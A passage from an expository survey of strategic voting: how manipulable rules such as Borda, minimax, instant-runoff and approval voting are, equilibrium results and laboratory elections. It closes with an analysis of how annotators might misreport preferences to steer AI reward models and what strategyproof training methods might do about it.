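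With five options, ranking the rules by rate gives nearly the same order as ranking them by threshold in both collections. The main exceptions are Bucklin and Coombs, which are not in the table above. Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Young's rule all have the same threshold, and their rates are within half a percentage point of one another. Rates are much lower in the political elections than in the Netflix data, so the evidence is better for ranking the rules than for predicting the rate in any particular election.

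The samples are also smaller than they look, because Durand made the FairVote profiles by slightly altering 162 real elections, an average of 62 versions of each, and the Netflix profiles from 2,243 originals. He completed truncated ballots at random. In Alaska, this would divide the voters who ranked only Palin about equally between Begich and Peltola, although most of them probably preferred Begich. Random completion might therefore make some elections look closer, or safer, than they were.

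### What a voter must know

All these rates assume that the group knows every other ballot. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, study what a single voter can do when she knows less about the other ballots. They call a misreport a dominating manipulation if it gives her a better winner than an honest ballot would in at least one profile consistent with what she knows, and a worse winner in none.

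If ties go to y under the Borda rule, for example, one of the yxz voters can elect y by reporting yzx. She can do this safely if she knows the totals that honest ballots would produce. If she knows nothing about the other ballots, she risks electing z, her last choice.

Conitzer and his co-authors prove that with no information about the other ballots, no voter has a dominating manipulation under Borda or any Condorcet-consistent rule. For Condorcet-consistent rules, the proof is simplest when the number of other voters is even. Any misreport must rank some option b above an option a that the voter prefers. The other voters might split evenly between a and b and all rank both above everything else, in which case an honest ballot makes a the Condorcet winner and the misreport makes b the Condorcet winner. Under most rules, telling voters only who is currently winning doesn't create a dominating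 manipulation either, but publishing the scores often does.

This protects against manipulation by voters who refuse to take any risk. But a voter who thinks a misreport will probably help may accept a small chance that it backfires, as most people do when they vote tactically based on polls.

### Hard problems and easy elections

Finding a dominating manipulation can be much harder when a voter knows most of each ballot but not all of it. Under the Borda rule, she can solve the problem quickly with full information, but Conitzer and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even if she lacks at most four pairwise comparisons from each ballot. Missing comparisons also make the problem hard under minimax and Copeland, but it stays easy under plurality.

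*Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2018) distinguishes three goals for manipulators who want to elect an option c and know only part of every other voter's ballot.

| Goal | The manipulators' ballots must elect c in | One manipulator, Borda or minimax |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least one completion of the other ballots | hard |
| Opportunistic | every completion in which they could possibly elect c | hard |
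| Strong | every completion | easy |

Under Copeland, even the strong goal is computationally hard for one manipulator, while under plurality all three goals are easy. Minimax is hard for two or more manipulators to manipulate, even if they know every ballot in full. Dey and his co-authors conclude that computational hardness is still an obstacle to manipulation in realistic conditions, though they acknowledge a large body of work that finds it a weak obstacle.

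The weaker reading seems more plausible for most elections. A voter who could be certain of success under Borda or minimax can find the right ballot quickly, so the hard cases are those in which success is uncertain. These results also describe how the worst case grows with the number of options. With five options there are only 120 complete rankings, and a computer can try all of them against thousands of likely profiles. Instant-runoff is NP-hard to manipulate even for one voter with full information, but with m options and n voters, an exact method for groups takes time proportional to m! × n, which is manageable when m is 5. A voter also needs only a ballot that does better on average than an honest one, not a proof that it is the best possible.

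### Neural networks as manipulators

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested whether a manipulator can learn to vote strategically with limited information. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, in 26 sizes, to vote in elections with 3 to 6 candidates and 5 to 21 voters. Each network received one voter's utilities for the candidates and one kind of information about the electorate, such as the candidates' first-place totals, the margin between each pair of candidates, the majority winner of each pair, or only the candidate who would win if everyone voted honestly. The network then chose a ranking to submit, while all the other voters voted honestly.

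The researchers measured the average gain in expected utility over honest voting, as a share of the gap between the voter's best and worst candidates. They compared this gain with that of an ideal manipulator who sees every ballot. The eight rules were plurality, instant-runoff, Borda, Black, minimax, Nanson, and two newer Condorcet-consistent rules, Split Cycle and Stable Voting.

Borda was highly manipulable even by networks given only the winner of each pairwise contest, and smaller networks could learn to manipulate it than were needed for Stable Voting. Black's rule shared some of this weakness because it uses Borda when there is a majority cycle. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable overall. When voters and candidates had positions in a two-dimensional political space, even the best networks could not gain on average against minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson.

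An ideal manipulator could gain more under instant-runoff than under some other rules, but instant-runoff was hard for networks to exploit with limited information. The kind of information also mattered. Networks given only the sincere winner achieved 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal gain against instant-runoff, but gained almost nothing or lost against minimax and Split Cycle. With six candidates, the first-place totals, which ordinary opinion polls report, were practically useless except against plurality.

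Computational hardness gave little protection against manipulation. Manipulating Nanson's rule is NP-hard when the number of candidates is not fixed, but the networks learned to do it profitably in two of the three preference models. However, the networks achieved a smaller share of the ideal gain as the number of candidates rose from three to six.

Holliday and colleagues find minimax harder to manipulate than instant-runoff, while Durand finds the reverse, because Holliday and colleagues consider a single voter and Durand considers groups. A single voter can change the result only when it is already very close, and under minimax she must usually create a cycle to do so. A large group can create a cycle much more easily.

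## When strategic voters still elect the Condorcet winner

Estimates of how often manipulation succeeds assume that everyone outside the manipulating group votes honestly. In a real election the other voters can vote strategically too, and the result may be better than if everyone had been honest. In the eleven-voter profile (five yxz, four zxy, two xyz), the four zxy voters can elect x instead of y under plurality by voting for x. The supporters of y can't respond, because all five already vote for y.

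### Nash and strong equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no voter can get an outcome she prefers by changing only her own ballot. With many voters, this rules out very little. If all eleven voters choose z under plurality, z wins even though it loses the majority comparison with each of the other two candidates, and no single voter can prevent it. Laslier (2006) observes in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* that any lead of three votes is enough for such an equilibrium, and calls Nash equilibrium "a powerless tool" in most large votes.

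Theorists often also assume that nobody casts a weakly dominated vote, meaning one that never does better than some other vote and sometimes does worse. Under plurality, this only rules out voting for one's last choice, so the seven voters who rank z last cannot help elect it. But if all seven vote for y, y wins by 7 to 4, and neither of the two xyz voters can change that alone.

In a strong equilibrium, no group of voters can all get an outcome they prefer by changing their ballots together while the rest keep theirs. Option y can no longer win in equilibrium, because the six voters who prefer x to y can elect x by all voting for it. Nor can z, because seven voters prefer x to z. But when x leads y by 6 to 5, no group can gain, since only five voters prefer y to x and only four prefer z to x.

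Sertel and Sanver (2004), in *Strong equilibrium outcomes of voting games are the generalized Condorcet winners*, prove a general version for rules that always pick one winner, treat voters alike and elect any option that more than half of the voters rank first. If the number of voters is odd and their rankings are strict, an option can win in a strong equilibrium exactly when it is the Condorcet winner. With an even number of voters, a Condorcet winner can still win. An option that ties some pairwise comparisons may win too, but one that loses any can't.

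This is the proof for an odd number of voters. If the elected option loses a comparison to y, the majority that prefers y can elect it by ranking it first. If x is the Condorcet winner and everyone ranks x first, any group that prefers another option contains less than half of the voters, so x keeps a majority of first places whatever the group does.

Plurality and instant-runoff meet these conditions even though neither is Condorcet-consistent. Condorcet-consistent rules also meet them if they treat voters alike and always pick one winner. The Borda rule doesn't, because a majority's first choice can lose under it. With an odd number of voters, only a Condorcet winner can win in a strong equilibrium under Borda. But with m options, the theorem guarantees such an equilibrium only if, for each rival, fewer than about 1/m of the voters prefer that rival to the Condorcet winner. Much worse outcomes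 can survive under rules that require a supermajority. If eight of the eleven voters must rank an option first to replace z, the status quo, then z stays in place because only seven want to replace it.

Sertel and Sanver also allow voters to be indifferent, which affects the result when preferences are partial. Suppose the five voters who favour y have no preference between x and z. Then z beats x by 4 to 2, which creates a majority cycle by margins. But four voters are too few to overturn x, while six can overturn y and seven can overturn z, so x is still the only option that can win in a strong equilibrium.

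The theorem guarantees that the Condorcet winner is elected, but not that voters submit honest ballots. Under minimax, honest ballots from the eleven voters are not a strong equilibrium, because the yxz voters can elect y by burying x. In the equilibrium where everyone ranks x first, nine of the eleven voters misreport their first choice. Their ballots therefore don't show what they want, though revealing preferences is one purpose of honest reporting.

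Electing the Condorcet winner can also depend on voters keeping their agreements. Suppose three voters with the rankings xyz, yxz and zxy all vote for y under plurality, and ties go to z. Option x is the Condorcet winner, and the first and third voters could elect it together. But if the first votes for x, the third does better by voting for z, which creates a three-way tie that z wins. Since z is the first voter's last choice, she has good reason not to attempt the agreement. Sertel and Sanver use this example to show that y can remain a stable outcome if the only agreements considered are those that members would keep.

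With an odd number of voters and strict rankings, rules that meet the theorem's conditions have no strong equilibrium if there is no Condorcet winner.

### Eliminating one option at a time

Strong equilibrium doesn't explain how voters come to agree on x. *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting* (Bag, Sabourian and Winter, 2007) shows that separate rounds of voting can get x elected without any agreement. In the simplest version, each voter names one option, the option with the fewest votes is eliminated, and everyone votes again until one option remains. Conservative members of the British parliament used roughly this procedure in 2001 and 2005 to narrow the candidates for party leader to two.

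If the eleven voters are honest in every round, y wins, as under instant-runoff. If they look ahead, they can elect x instead. In a final round between two options, everyone votes for the one she prefers, so x would beat either rival and y would beat z. In the first round, the voters can therefore predict that y will win if x is eliminated and that x will win otherwise. The six who prefer x to y all vote for x, which is enough to get it into the final round.

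Bag and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner always wins in such equilibria. They assume that the number of voters is odd, that everyone knows everyone's strict ranking, that nobody casts a weakly dominated vote in any round, and that votes depend only on which options remain. With k options, an equilibrium exists if there are at least 2k − 1 voters. The result also holds for other ways of choosing which option to eliminate, including Borda scores, as long as any majority can protect an option in each round. If there is no Condorcet winner, the winner comes from the Smith set.

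The guarantee fails if voting stops as soon as one option has a majority, or if the first round removes all but two options. It also fails if voters submit a single ranking at the start, as in instant-runoff, because they can no longer reason backwards from later rounds. Voters name only one option in each round, but with twenty options the procedure needs nineteen rounds. Voters must also know enough about one another to predict how every later round would end.

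Some voters seem to look ahead. In both Conservative contests, and in the 2005 vote to choose the host of the 2012 Olympics, some candidates received fewer votes in a later round than in an earlier one. If everyone had voted honestly and kept the same preferences, no candidate could have lost votes when a rival was removed.

### Approval voting and the leader rule

Approval voting needs only one round, in which each voter can vote for any number of options and the option with the most votes wins. Laslier (2009) shows in *The Leader Rule* how to vote in a large electorate, given a guess about which options will finish first and second. A voter should approve every option she likes better than the expected winner and none that she likes less. She should approve the expected winner only if she prefers it to the expected runner-up.

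A vote matters only when it makes or breaks a tie for first place. In Laslier's model, each vote has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded, so voters can't predict the totals exactly. As the electorate grows, an option becomes far more likely to tie for first place with the expected winner than with any other option. A voter therefore only needs to compare each option with the expected winner, and the expected winner with its closest rival.

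For an electorate with the same proportions as the eleven voters, the rule gives these ballots.

| Expected first and second | The five yxz voters approve | The four zxy voters approve | The two xyz voters approve | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y, then z | y | z and x | x and y | y 7, x 6, z 4 |
| y, then x | y | z and x | x | x 6, y 5, z 4 |
| x, then y | y | z and x | x | x 6, y 5, z 4 |

In the first row, voters expect the order of the options in an honest plurality poll, and y wins. But x comes second instead of z, so a poll of these approval votes would correct their expectation. Voters would then expect y first and x second, and x would win. The votes match what voters expected only in the last row.

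Laslier's proof uses the same arithmetic. If the expectation is correct and no totals are tied, every voter approves exactly one of the top two. The winner has more votes than the runner-up, so most voters prefer it to the runner-up. Every other option's total is the number of voters who prefer it to the winner, which is smaller than the runner-up's total. The winner therefore beats every other option. If there is a Condorcet winner with a single strongest challenger, there is exactly one equilibrium without ties. In a majority cycle, by contrast, any option that voters expect to win would lose to another.

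Voters thus need to know only which two options are ahead, and they submit much less than a ranking. The ballots in the last row don't show that the five yxz voters prefer x to z. If those five leave out that comparison under minimax by margins, y wins. Under approval voting, x still wins, because the four zxy voters already support x against y. Partial ballots can be enough to elect the Condorcet winner, but only if voters' expectations are right. The two xyz voters approve y in one row but not in the next, although their preferences haven't changed.

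### Counterexamples for approval voting

De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier (2005), in *Approval Voting*, give examples in which voters who reason carefully about strategy do not elect the Condorcet winner. In one, three voters value four options as follows.

| Voter | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Everyone ranks d second, and it beats each of the others by 2 to 1. But if the voters repeatedly discard dominated ballots, each ends up approving only her favourite, so d gets no votes and the result is a lottery among a, b and c. This may not be so bad, because every voter expects 11/3 (about 3.7) from the lottery and would get only 3 from d.

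Another of their examples has an equilibrium that is harder to defend. It survives strict tests of stability, but the Condorcet winner wins with probability 1/64, while an option that loses every pairwise comparison wins with probability 31/64. One voter approves her first and third choices but not her second. With the same preferences under plurality, the only stable outcome is that the Condorcet winner is elected.

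These examples have only three voters, so ties among several options are quite likely, whereas Laslier's result depends on such ties being negligible. A large electorate doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Condorcet consistency of approval voting* models the number of voters as random and finds an equilibrium in which an option loses although more than half of the voters rank it first. Laslier notes that uncertainty about who will vote makes errors in different options' totals move together. For instance, if fewer zxy voters turn out than expected, x and z both lose votes. Campaigns usually worry more about turnout than about votes going unrecorded, so his assumption of independent errors seems to be the weakest part of the argument.

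### Asking voters about the electorate

In *Condorcet Completion Methods that Inhibit Manipulation through Exploiting Knowledge of Electorate Preferences* (2014), Richard Potthoff tries to make honest rankings an equilibrium. On one type of ballot, each voter gives two rankings, her own and the one she thinks the electorate as a whole has. The rule elects the Condorcet winner of the voters' own rankings if there is one, and uses the second rankings only to settle cycles.

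With three options, one version settles a cycle by counting approval votes derived from the ballots. A voter counts as approving only her first choice if she reports that it is also the electorate's first choice, and as approving her top two otherwise. Suppose the five yxz voters bury x to create a cycle, and everyone else honestly reports xyz as the electorate's ranking. The four zxy voters then approve z and x, and the two xyz voters approve only x, so x has six approvals. Option y can get at most five, whatever its supporters report about the electorate, so burying x doesn't elect y.

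Potthoff proves that under such rules, no group of voters with the same ranking can gain by voting insincerely if everyone else is honest. The proofs assume that all voters know the electorate's preferences. They also exclude sincere profiles with cycles, though some exclude only those without a Condorcet winner. The ballots are much more demanding than approval ballots. Potthoff considers simpler systems from his earlier work better suited to large public elections, though they resist manipulation less well.

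### Laboratory elections

In *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996) tested how people vote when they know everyone's preferences. They ran six sessions with 28 students each and held 288 elections in groups of 14. Payments depended on which candidate won.

| Number of voters | If Orange wins | If Green wins | If Blue wins |
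|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Blue loses to both Orange and Green by 8 to 6. Orange and Green tie with each other, so there is no Condorcet winner, and the experiment tests only whether a majority can avoid electing Blue. Blue can't win in a strong equilibrium, because the eight voters who prefer Orange to Blue can elect Orange under all three rules in the study. Blue still won a substantial share of the elections, counting a tie as a fraction of a win.

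| Rule | Blue's share of wins without polls | With polls |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 26% | 20% |
| Approval | 19% | 15% |
| Borda | 10% | 11% |

Honest voting would have elected Blue every time under plurality and never under Borda, so strategic voting prevented most of Blue's wins under plurality and probably caused its few wins under Borda. The differences between the rules are only suggestive, because a test of plurality against the other two gives a p-value of 0.064 and each combination of rule and polling had only one session.

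Voters under plurality often abandoned their favourite. In the session with polls, Orange or Green always came last or tied for last, with an average of 10 per cent of the votes, or about 1.4 out of 14. Each had four natural supporters, so roughly two-thirds of the trailing candidate's supporters must have voted for someone else or abstained.

Polls helped voters choose which candidate to support. In 44 plurality polls, either Orange or Green led the other, and the one ahead won or tied for first place in 41 of the elections that followed. In the other four polls, Orange and Green were level, and Blue then won three times and tied once. Under approval voting and Borda, poll leaders often lost, apparently because voters used the polls to see how serious a threat Blue was. Blue led nine Borda polls but won or tied for first in only one of the elections that followed.

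Experience also mattered. Each group voted eight times with the same candidates, and under plurality with polls, five of Blue's six outright wins came in the first two rounds. Few public electorates get so much practice or know one another's preferences so precisely. Coordination could fail even with that practice and knowledge. In one plurality group without polls, two supporters of the trailing candidate refused to switch, and Green and Blue tied in each of the last six elections.

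When a majority did coordinate, the choice between Orange and Green sometimes had little to do with preferences. *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1993), which reported an earlier experiment with a similar design, found that the winner was usually whichever of the majority's two candidates came first on the ballot.

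## Annotators who try to steer an AI model

The students in these experiments knew what each result was worth to everyone else. Annotators who compare an AI model's responses usually know much less about one another, and they may not know how the developer will combine their answers. But an annotator who wants the model to favour certain views can still answer some comparisons falsely, and the training method determines whether this helps her.

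### Burying a response in a reward model

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda score when every pair of responses has equal weight. Kim and colleagues credit this result to Anand Siththaranjan and co-authors (2024).

The reward model is therefore vulnerable to burying, as the Borda rule is. If the eleven voters (five yxz, four zxy, two xyz) answer honestly, x has the highest reward, 0.25, and y has 0.12. Suppose two of the five who favour y choose z whenever they compare it with x. The best-fitting rewards are then 0.12 for y, 0 for x and −0.12 for z, so training pushes the model towards y, although annotators still prefer x to y by 6 to 5. The two lied only when comparing x with z, so a developer who checked only the comparisons between x and y would find nothing wrong.

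Even then, the model may not give y every time. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the penalty for drifting from the starting model leaves the trained model somewhere between its old behaviour and always giving the response with the highest reward.

How developers choose the pairs also affects how well burying works. Suppose they draw both responses independently from the same pool, in which response j has share q(j). Let s(i, j) be the share of annotators who prefer i to j, with s(i, i) = 1/2. The best fit then satisfies, for every response i,

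Σⱼ q(j) / (1 + e^−(r(i) − r(j))) = Σⱼ q(j) s(i, j).

The left side is the same increasing function of r(i) for every response, so the rewards rank responses by how often they beat a random draw from the pool. This is the Borda order if all responses have equal shares of the pool. The table shows which option has the highest reward in the eleven-voter example as more of the five yxz voters bury x.

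| Shares of x, y and z in the pool | No buriers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 50% | x | y | y | y | y | y |
| One third each | x | x and y tie | y | y | y and z tie | z |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | x | x | x | x | z | z |

When z makes up half the pool, x's reward depends mostly on comparisons with z, which are the ones the buriers falsify. One burier is then enough to put y on top, and y stays there even if all five take part. When z is rare, the buriers can't get y to the top. A pool full of weak responses therefore makes burying easier.

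### Training against an opponent

Some developers use Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the reward model with a model that predicts which of two responses a randomly chosen person would prefer. They then train the language model to do as well as possible against the strongest opponent, where the response that more people prefer wins. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery, so the trained model always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one.

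The main example is the earlier profile, in which three voters rank a first, b second and c third, and two rank b first, c second and a third. A reward model puts b on top although a majority ranks a first. If c were not an option, the reward model would put a on top. The two-player method picks a in both cases. In an even majority cycle, all the rewards should be equal, but small random differences in training would probably put one response slightly ahead and so bias the AI model towards it. The two-player method instead divides the probability among the responses.

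The method also tolerates errors in the size of a majority. Shi and colleagues consider games whose payoff is some function Ψ of the share t of people who prefer one response to the other. If no two responses tie, such a game always selects the Condorcet winner exactly when

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.

The learned preferences therefore only need to be on the correct side of one half. To guarantee a winner from the Smith set, a continuous payoff must also satisfy Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2). The log-odds, ln(t/(1 − t)), meet both conditions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between two rewards, so a developer can keep the usual scale and still select the Condorcet winner.

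This tolerance also helps against misreporting. If one of the five yxz voters buries x, x still beats z by 6 to 5, and the two-player method still gives x every time. But a misreport that reverses a majority can have a very large effect. Kim and colleagues use profiles like this one to prove that maximal lotteries put no useful limit on what a group can gain by misreporting. Of 600 annotators, 206 rank a first, 194 rank b first and 200 rank c first, and each group splits evenly over which of the other two comes second. Option a is the Condorcet winner, beating b by 306 to 294 and c by 303 to 297.

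Suppose the 100 annotators with the ranking cab claim to prefer b to a. Then b beats a by 394 to 206, while a still beats c and c still beats b, each by 303 to 297. The maximal lottery now gives c a probability of 94 per cent and a and b 3 per cent each. These annotators are one sixth of the total, and their lie about the other two options has raised their favourite's chance from zero to 94 per cent. Under the Borda rule the same lie would elect b, their last choice, so a group needs to know which method the developer uses before it can tell whether a lie will help.

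### How much harm one annotator can do

These examples involve rankings, but annotators may also differ in how strong their preferences are. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study a setting with k annotators that takes this into account. Each annotator's reward for a response is a sum of d known features, such as accuracy or warmth, weighted by her own priorities. Each annotator compares n pairs that the developer has fixed in advance. An honest annotator's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model for her true weights, while a strategic annotator answers as if she had different weights. She cares only about how the final AI model behaves. The developer wants to maximise the annotators' average reward, which may not lead to the Condorcet winner.

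Suppose one of two annotators values only accuracy and the other values only warmth. Response a scores 1/2 on both features, and response b scores 3/4 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both annotators answer honestly, the total reward is 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so the developer chooses a. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes accuracy, a's apparent total falls to 1/2 and the developer chooses b, which is worth 3/4 to her, while a is worth 1/2. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator or group.

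One annotator's false claim can do almost total damage. In a version of the paper's worst case, there are ten annotators, and nobody may claim a weight above 9. Nine of them give accuracy a weight of 1 and care about nothing else. The tenth cares only about a certain style. Response a is very accurate, while response b is very long and has a slight trace of that style. Nobody cares about length, but the tenth annotator claims to give it a weight of 9. This makes b's apparent total slightly higher than a's, so the developer chooses b, and the true total falls from about 9 to almost nothing.

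This case depends on one annotator claiming to feel nine times as strongly as any of the others, while the others report their feelings exactly. It also depends on a method that estimates each annotator's weights separately and adds them up. A majority vote would choose response a by 9 to 1. The example is therefore better evidence against trusting reported intensity than against collecting comparisons in general.

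Requiring strategyproofness can also greatly reduce the annotators' average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for any strategyproof method with k annotators, there are cases in which this average is at most about 1/k of the best possible, however much data the developer collects. Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favourite, worth 1 to her, and they all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Everything else is worth almost nothing to them. The shared second choice has a total value of 9.9, while each favourite has a total of about 1. By Gibbard's theorem, a strategyproof method can only mix dictatorships, which always select one annotator's favourite, with rules that choose between two fixed responses. Those rules could select the shared second choice, but if enough responses could fill that role, the method will almost never choose at least one of them,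 and that one may be the shared second choice.

The shared second choice is also the Condorcet winner, because nine of the ten annotators prefer it to any one annotator's favourite. A strategyproof method can thus miss both the majority's choice and the one with the highest total reward. But the bound describes the worst case, and if annotators have similar tastes, following one of them reduces the others' reward only slightly.

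### Taking the median annotator

To avoid the 1/k bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can set the model's average score on each feature separately, anywhere between two limits. The best model for any set of weights then has the highest possible score on every feature with a positive weight and the lowest on every feature with a negative weight.

If the developer knew everyone's weights, she could take the median weight for each feature and train the model to suit those medians. Annotators would then do best by being honest, for much the same reason as under the median rule for options on a line. With an odd number of annotators, the median has the same sign as most of their weights, so this amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

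In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy comparisons. The method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps.

1. Estimate each annotator's weights and a region that very probably contains the true ones.
2. Find every set of medians that could result from taking one point in each annotator's region.
3. Score each possible model by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

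Estimation errors can change the sign of a median, which leaves a small incentive to misreport. Apart from constants and logarithms, annotator i can gain at most

κᵢ √(d/n),

where κᵢ is large if her comparisons provide little information about some model the developer might train. Theories of learning from fixed data usually require good information only about the best model. Here it must cover all of them, because a misreport could lead the developer to any of them. The annotator can't change κᵢ, since she doesn't choose the pairs.

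If everyone answers honestly, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

√(d/k) + c k √(d/n),

where c measures how well the comparisons cover the best model. The term √(d/k) comes from using medians instead of averages, and the other comes from estimating the weights. The same bound holds if annotators use any strategy that is best for them whatever the others do.

With 100 annotators, ten features and c equal to 1, the estimation term falls to 0.1 only when each annotator makes ten million comparisons. This is an upper bound and may be far too pessimistic, but adding annotators increases it unless each of them also makes many more comparisons.

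The other term shrinks as more annotators join only if the population's mean and median weights are the same, as in a symmetric distribution. Suppose 60 per cent of people slightly dislike jokes, with a weight of −0.1, and 40 per cent like them a lot, with a weight of 1. The mean weight is 0.34, so a model that jokes as much as possible gives the highest average reward. But the median is −0.1 however many people the developer asks, so the method produces a model that jokes as little as possible. That model is the Condorcet winner, since 60 per cent of people prefer it to any other. It fails by the standard of average reward, but a developer who wants to follow the majority would consider it a success.

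Developers also probably cannot adjust features independently. More detailed answers are usually longer, for example, and more cautious ones are often less helpful. The guarantee does not cover such cases, so an annotator who dislikes long answers might gain by pretending to dislike detail.

### Limiting what a group can gain

Kim and colleagues accept that groups may gain by misreporting but try to limit how much. They treat all annotators who have the same favourite response as a group. A rule has *population-bounded manipulability* if a group with share w of the annotators can never, by misreporting, raise the probability of its favourite above

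γ₁w + γ₂,

where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. No group can then be certain of getting its favourite unless it includes everyone. Random dictatorship meets the strictest version, with γ₁ = 1, because a group's favourite can't win more often than the group's share.

Pooled comparisons give only an upper limit on each response's share of first choices, which is the lowest share it receives in any comparison. Kim and colleagues therefore make each response's probability proportional to that limit. For the eleven voters, the rule gives x a probability of 0.40, y 0.33 and z 0.27. The probabilities for y and z are each 73 per cent of their true shares of first choices, while the probability for x is more than twice its true share.

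This rule isn't strategyproof. If all five yxz voters bury x, x's lowest share falls from 6/11 to 2/11, while y's and z's stay at 5/11 and 4/11. The probabilities become 0.45 for y, 0.36 for z and 0.18 for x. The five voters gain if they value x at less than about 0.56, on a scale where y is worth 1 and z 0. But they can't raise y's probability above 5/11, their own share of the voters. Under a reward model, two of them could have made y the top response.

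The limit can be looser. In general, a group with share w can raise its favourite's probability to at most (1 + w)/2, which is 52.5 per cent for a group of 5 per cent. The property also covers only the group's favourite, so it does not limit how far a group can reduce the chance of a response it dislikes.

Kim and colleagues call a rule proportional if every response's chance of winning is at least some positive fraction of its share of first choices. They prove that no proportional rule is Condorcet-consistent, even with only two responses. If six people prefer x to y and five prefer y to x, the Condorcet criterion requires x to win for certain, but proportionality requires y to have some chance of winning.

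The compromise makes each response's probability proportional to u·e^(βu), where u is the response's lowest share in any comparison. A larger β shifts probability towards responses with a higher u.

| β | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| No upper limit (minimax) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As β grows, the rule approaches minimax, because the response with the highest u is the one whose worst defeat is smallest. The narrower the Condorcet winner's lead, the larger β must be to make that response nearly certain, so no single β suits every prompt.

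Kim and colleagues compared the methods using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens data. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons at random and trained each method on them. They measured how much a single group could raise the probability of its favourite film by misreporting. The average gain was 0.0611 for the reward model, 0.0124 for the two-player method, and about 0.0009 for their own rule with β = 1.

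The reward model's average of 0.0611 probably reflects a few large successes, because the method recommends a single film, so a group either gets its favourite or doesn't. If all 20 groups count equally, that average would mean about one group in sixteen could get its favourite recommended by misreporting.

A low gain isn't enough to recommend a rule, since a method that ignored the annotators and picked films at random would have a gain of zero. With β = 0, people preferred the rule's recommendation to a random film 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the reward model and 77 per cent for the two-player method. Raising β eventually brings the rule up to 78 per cent, but Kim and colleagues found it less manipulable than both alternatives only for values of β up to about 10. They also fine-tuned a small language model with their rule, but tested only how proportional and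 popular its responses were, without any misreporting.

### Voting on one query at a time

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) divide the decision into separate choices between two responses, one for each query the model will face. As in the median method, an annotator's utility from a response is a weighted sum of its features. Her total utility is the average over all queries. They prove that voting separately on each query is strategyproof, provided that an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely to be chosen.

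Under some voting procedures, an annotator's vote on a query can only move that query's result in the direction she votes, and it doesn't affect any other query. She then does best by voting for the response she prefers each time. Exaggerating doesn't help, because only the direction of her preference counts. Majority voting on each query works this way. So does letting a randomly chosen annotator decide each query, which gives everyone the same expected utility as random dictatorship.

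Majority voting on each query can still produce a combination of answers that most annotators dislike. Suppose five annotators vote yes (Y) or no (N) on three queries that matter equally to all of them.

| Annotator | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Answers she agrees with under YYY | Answers she agrees with under NNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | N | N | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | N | Y | N | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | N | N | Y | 1 | 2 |
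| 4 | Y | Y | Y | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | 3 | 0 |

Yes wins every query by 3 to 2, but three of the five annotators would prefer a model that answered no to everything.

But NNN isn't a Condorcet winner either, because annotators 1, 4 and 5 prefer YNN to it. If the number of annotators is odd, nobody is indifferent on any query and the model can answer each query independently, majority voting on each query selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Any other combination of answers goes against the majority on at least one query. Reversing only that answer gives a combination that the same majority prefers, so the original can't be the Condorcet winner.

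Strategyproofness and the Condorcet criterion are compatible here, as they are for options on a line, because the model restricts what people can prefer. Burying uses the comparison of x with z to influence the contest between x and y, but separate votes don't affect each other.

The restriction is strong. Most prompts have far more than two possible responses, and choosing one by majority brings the conflict back. Utilities may also fail to add up across queries. Suppose an annotator mainly wants the model to treat requests for jokes about two political parties the same way. If she expects it to refuse one request, she may vote to refuse the other too, even though she would rather it told both jokes.

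Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary training on pooled comparisons is strategyproof in their model if annotators answer without error and each query is as frequent in training as it will be in use. This result seems to contradict the Borda argument. Under these conditions, the trained AI model has the same effect on everyone's utility as one that answers each query by asking a randomly chosen annotator.

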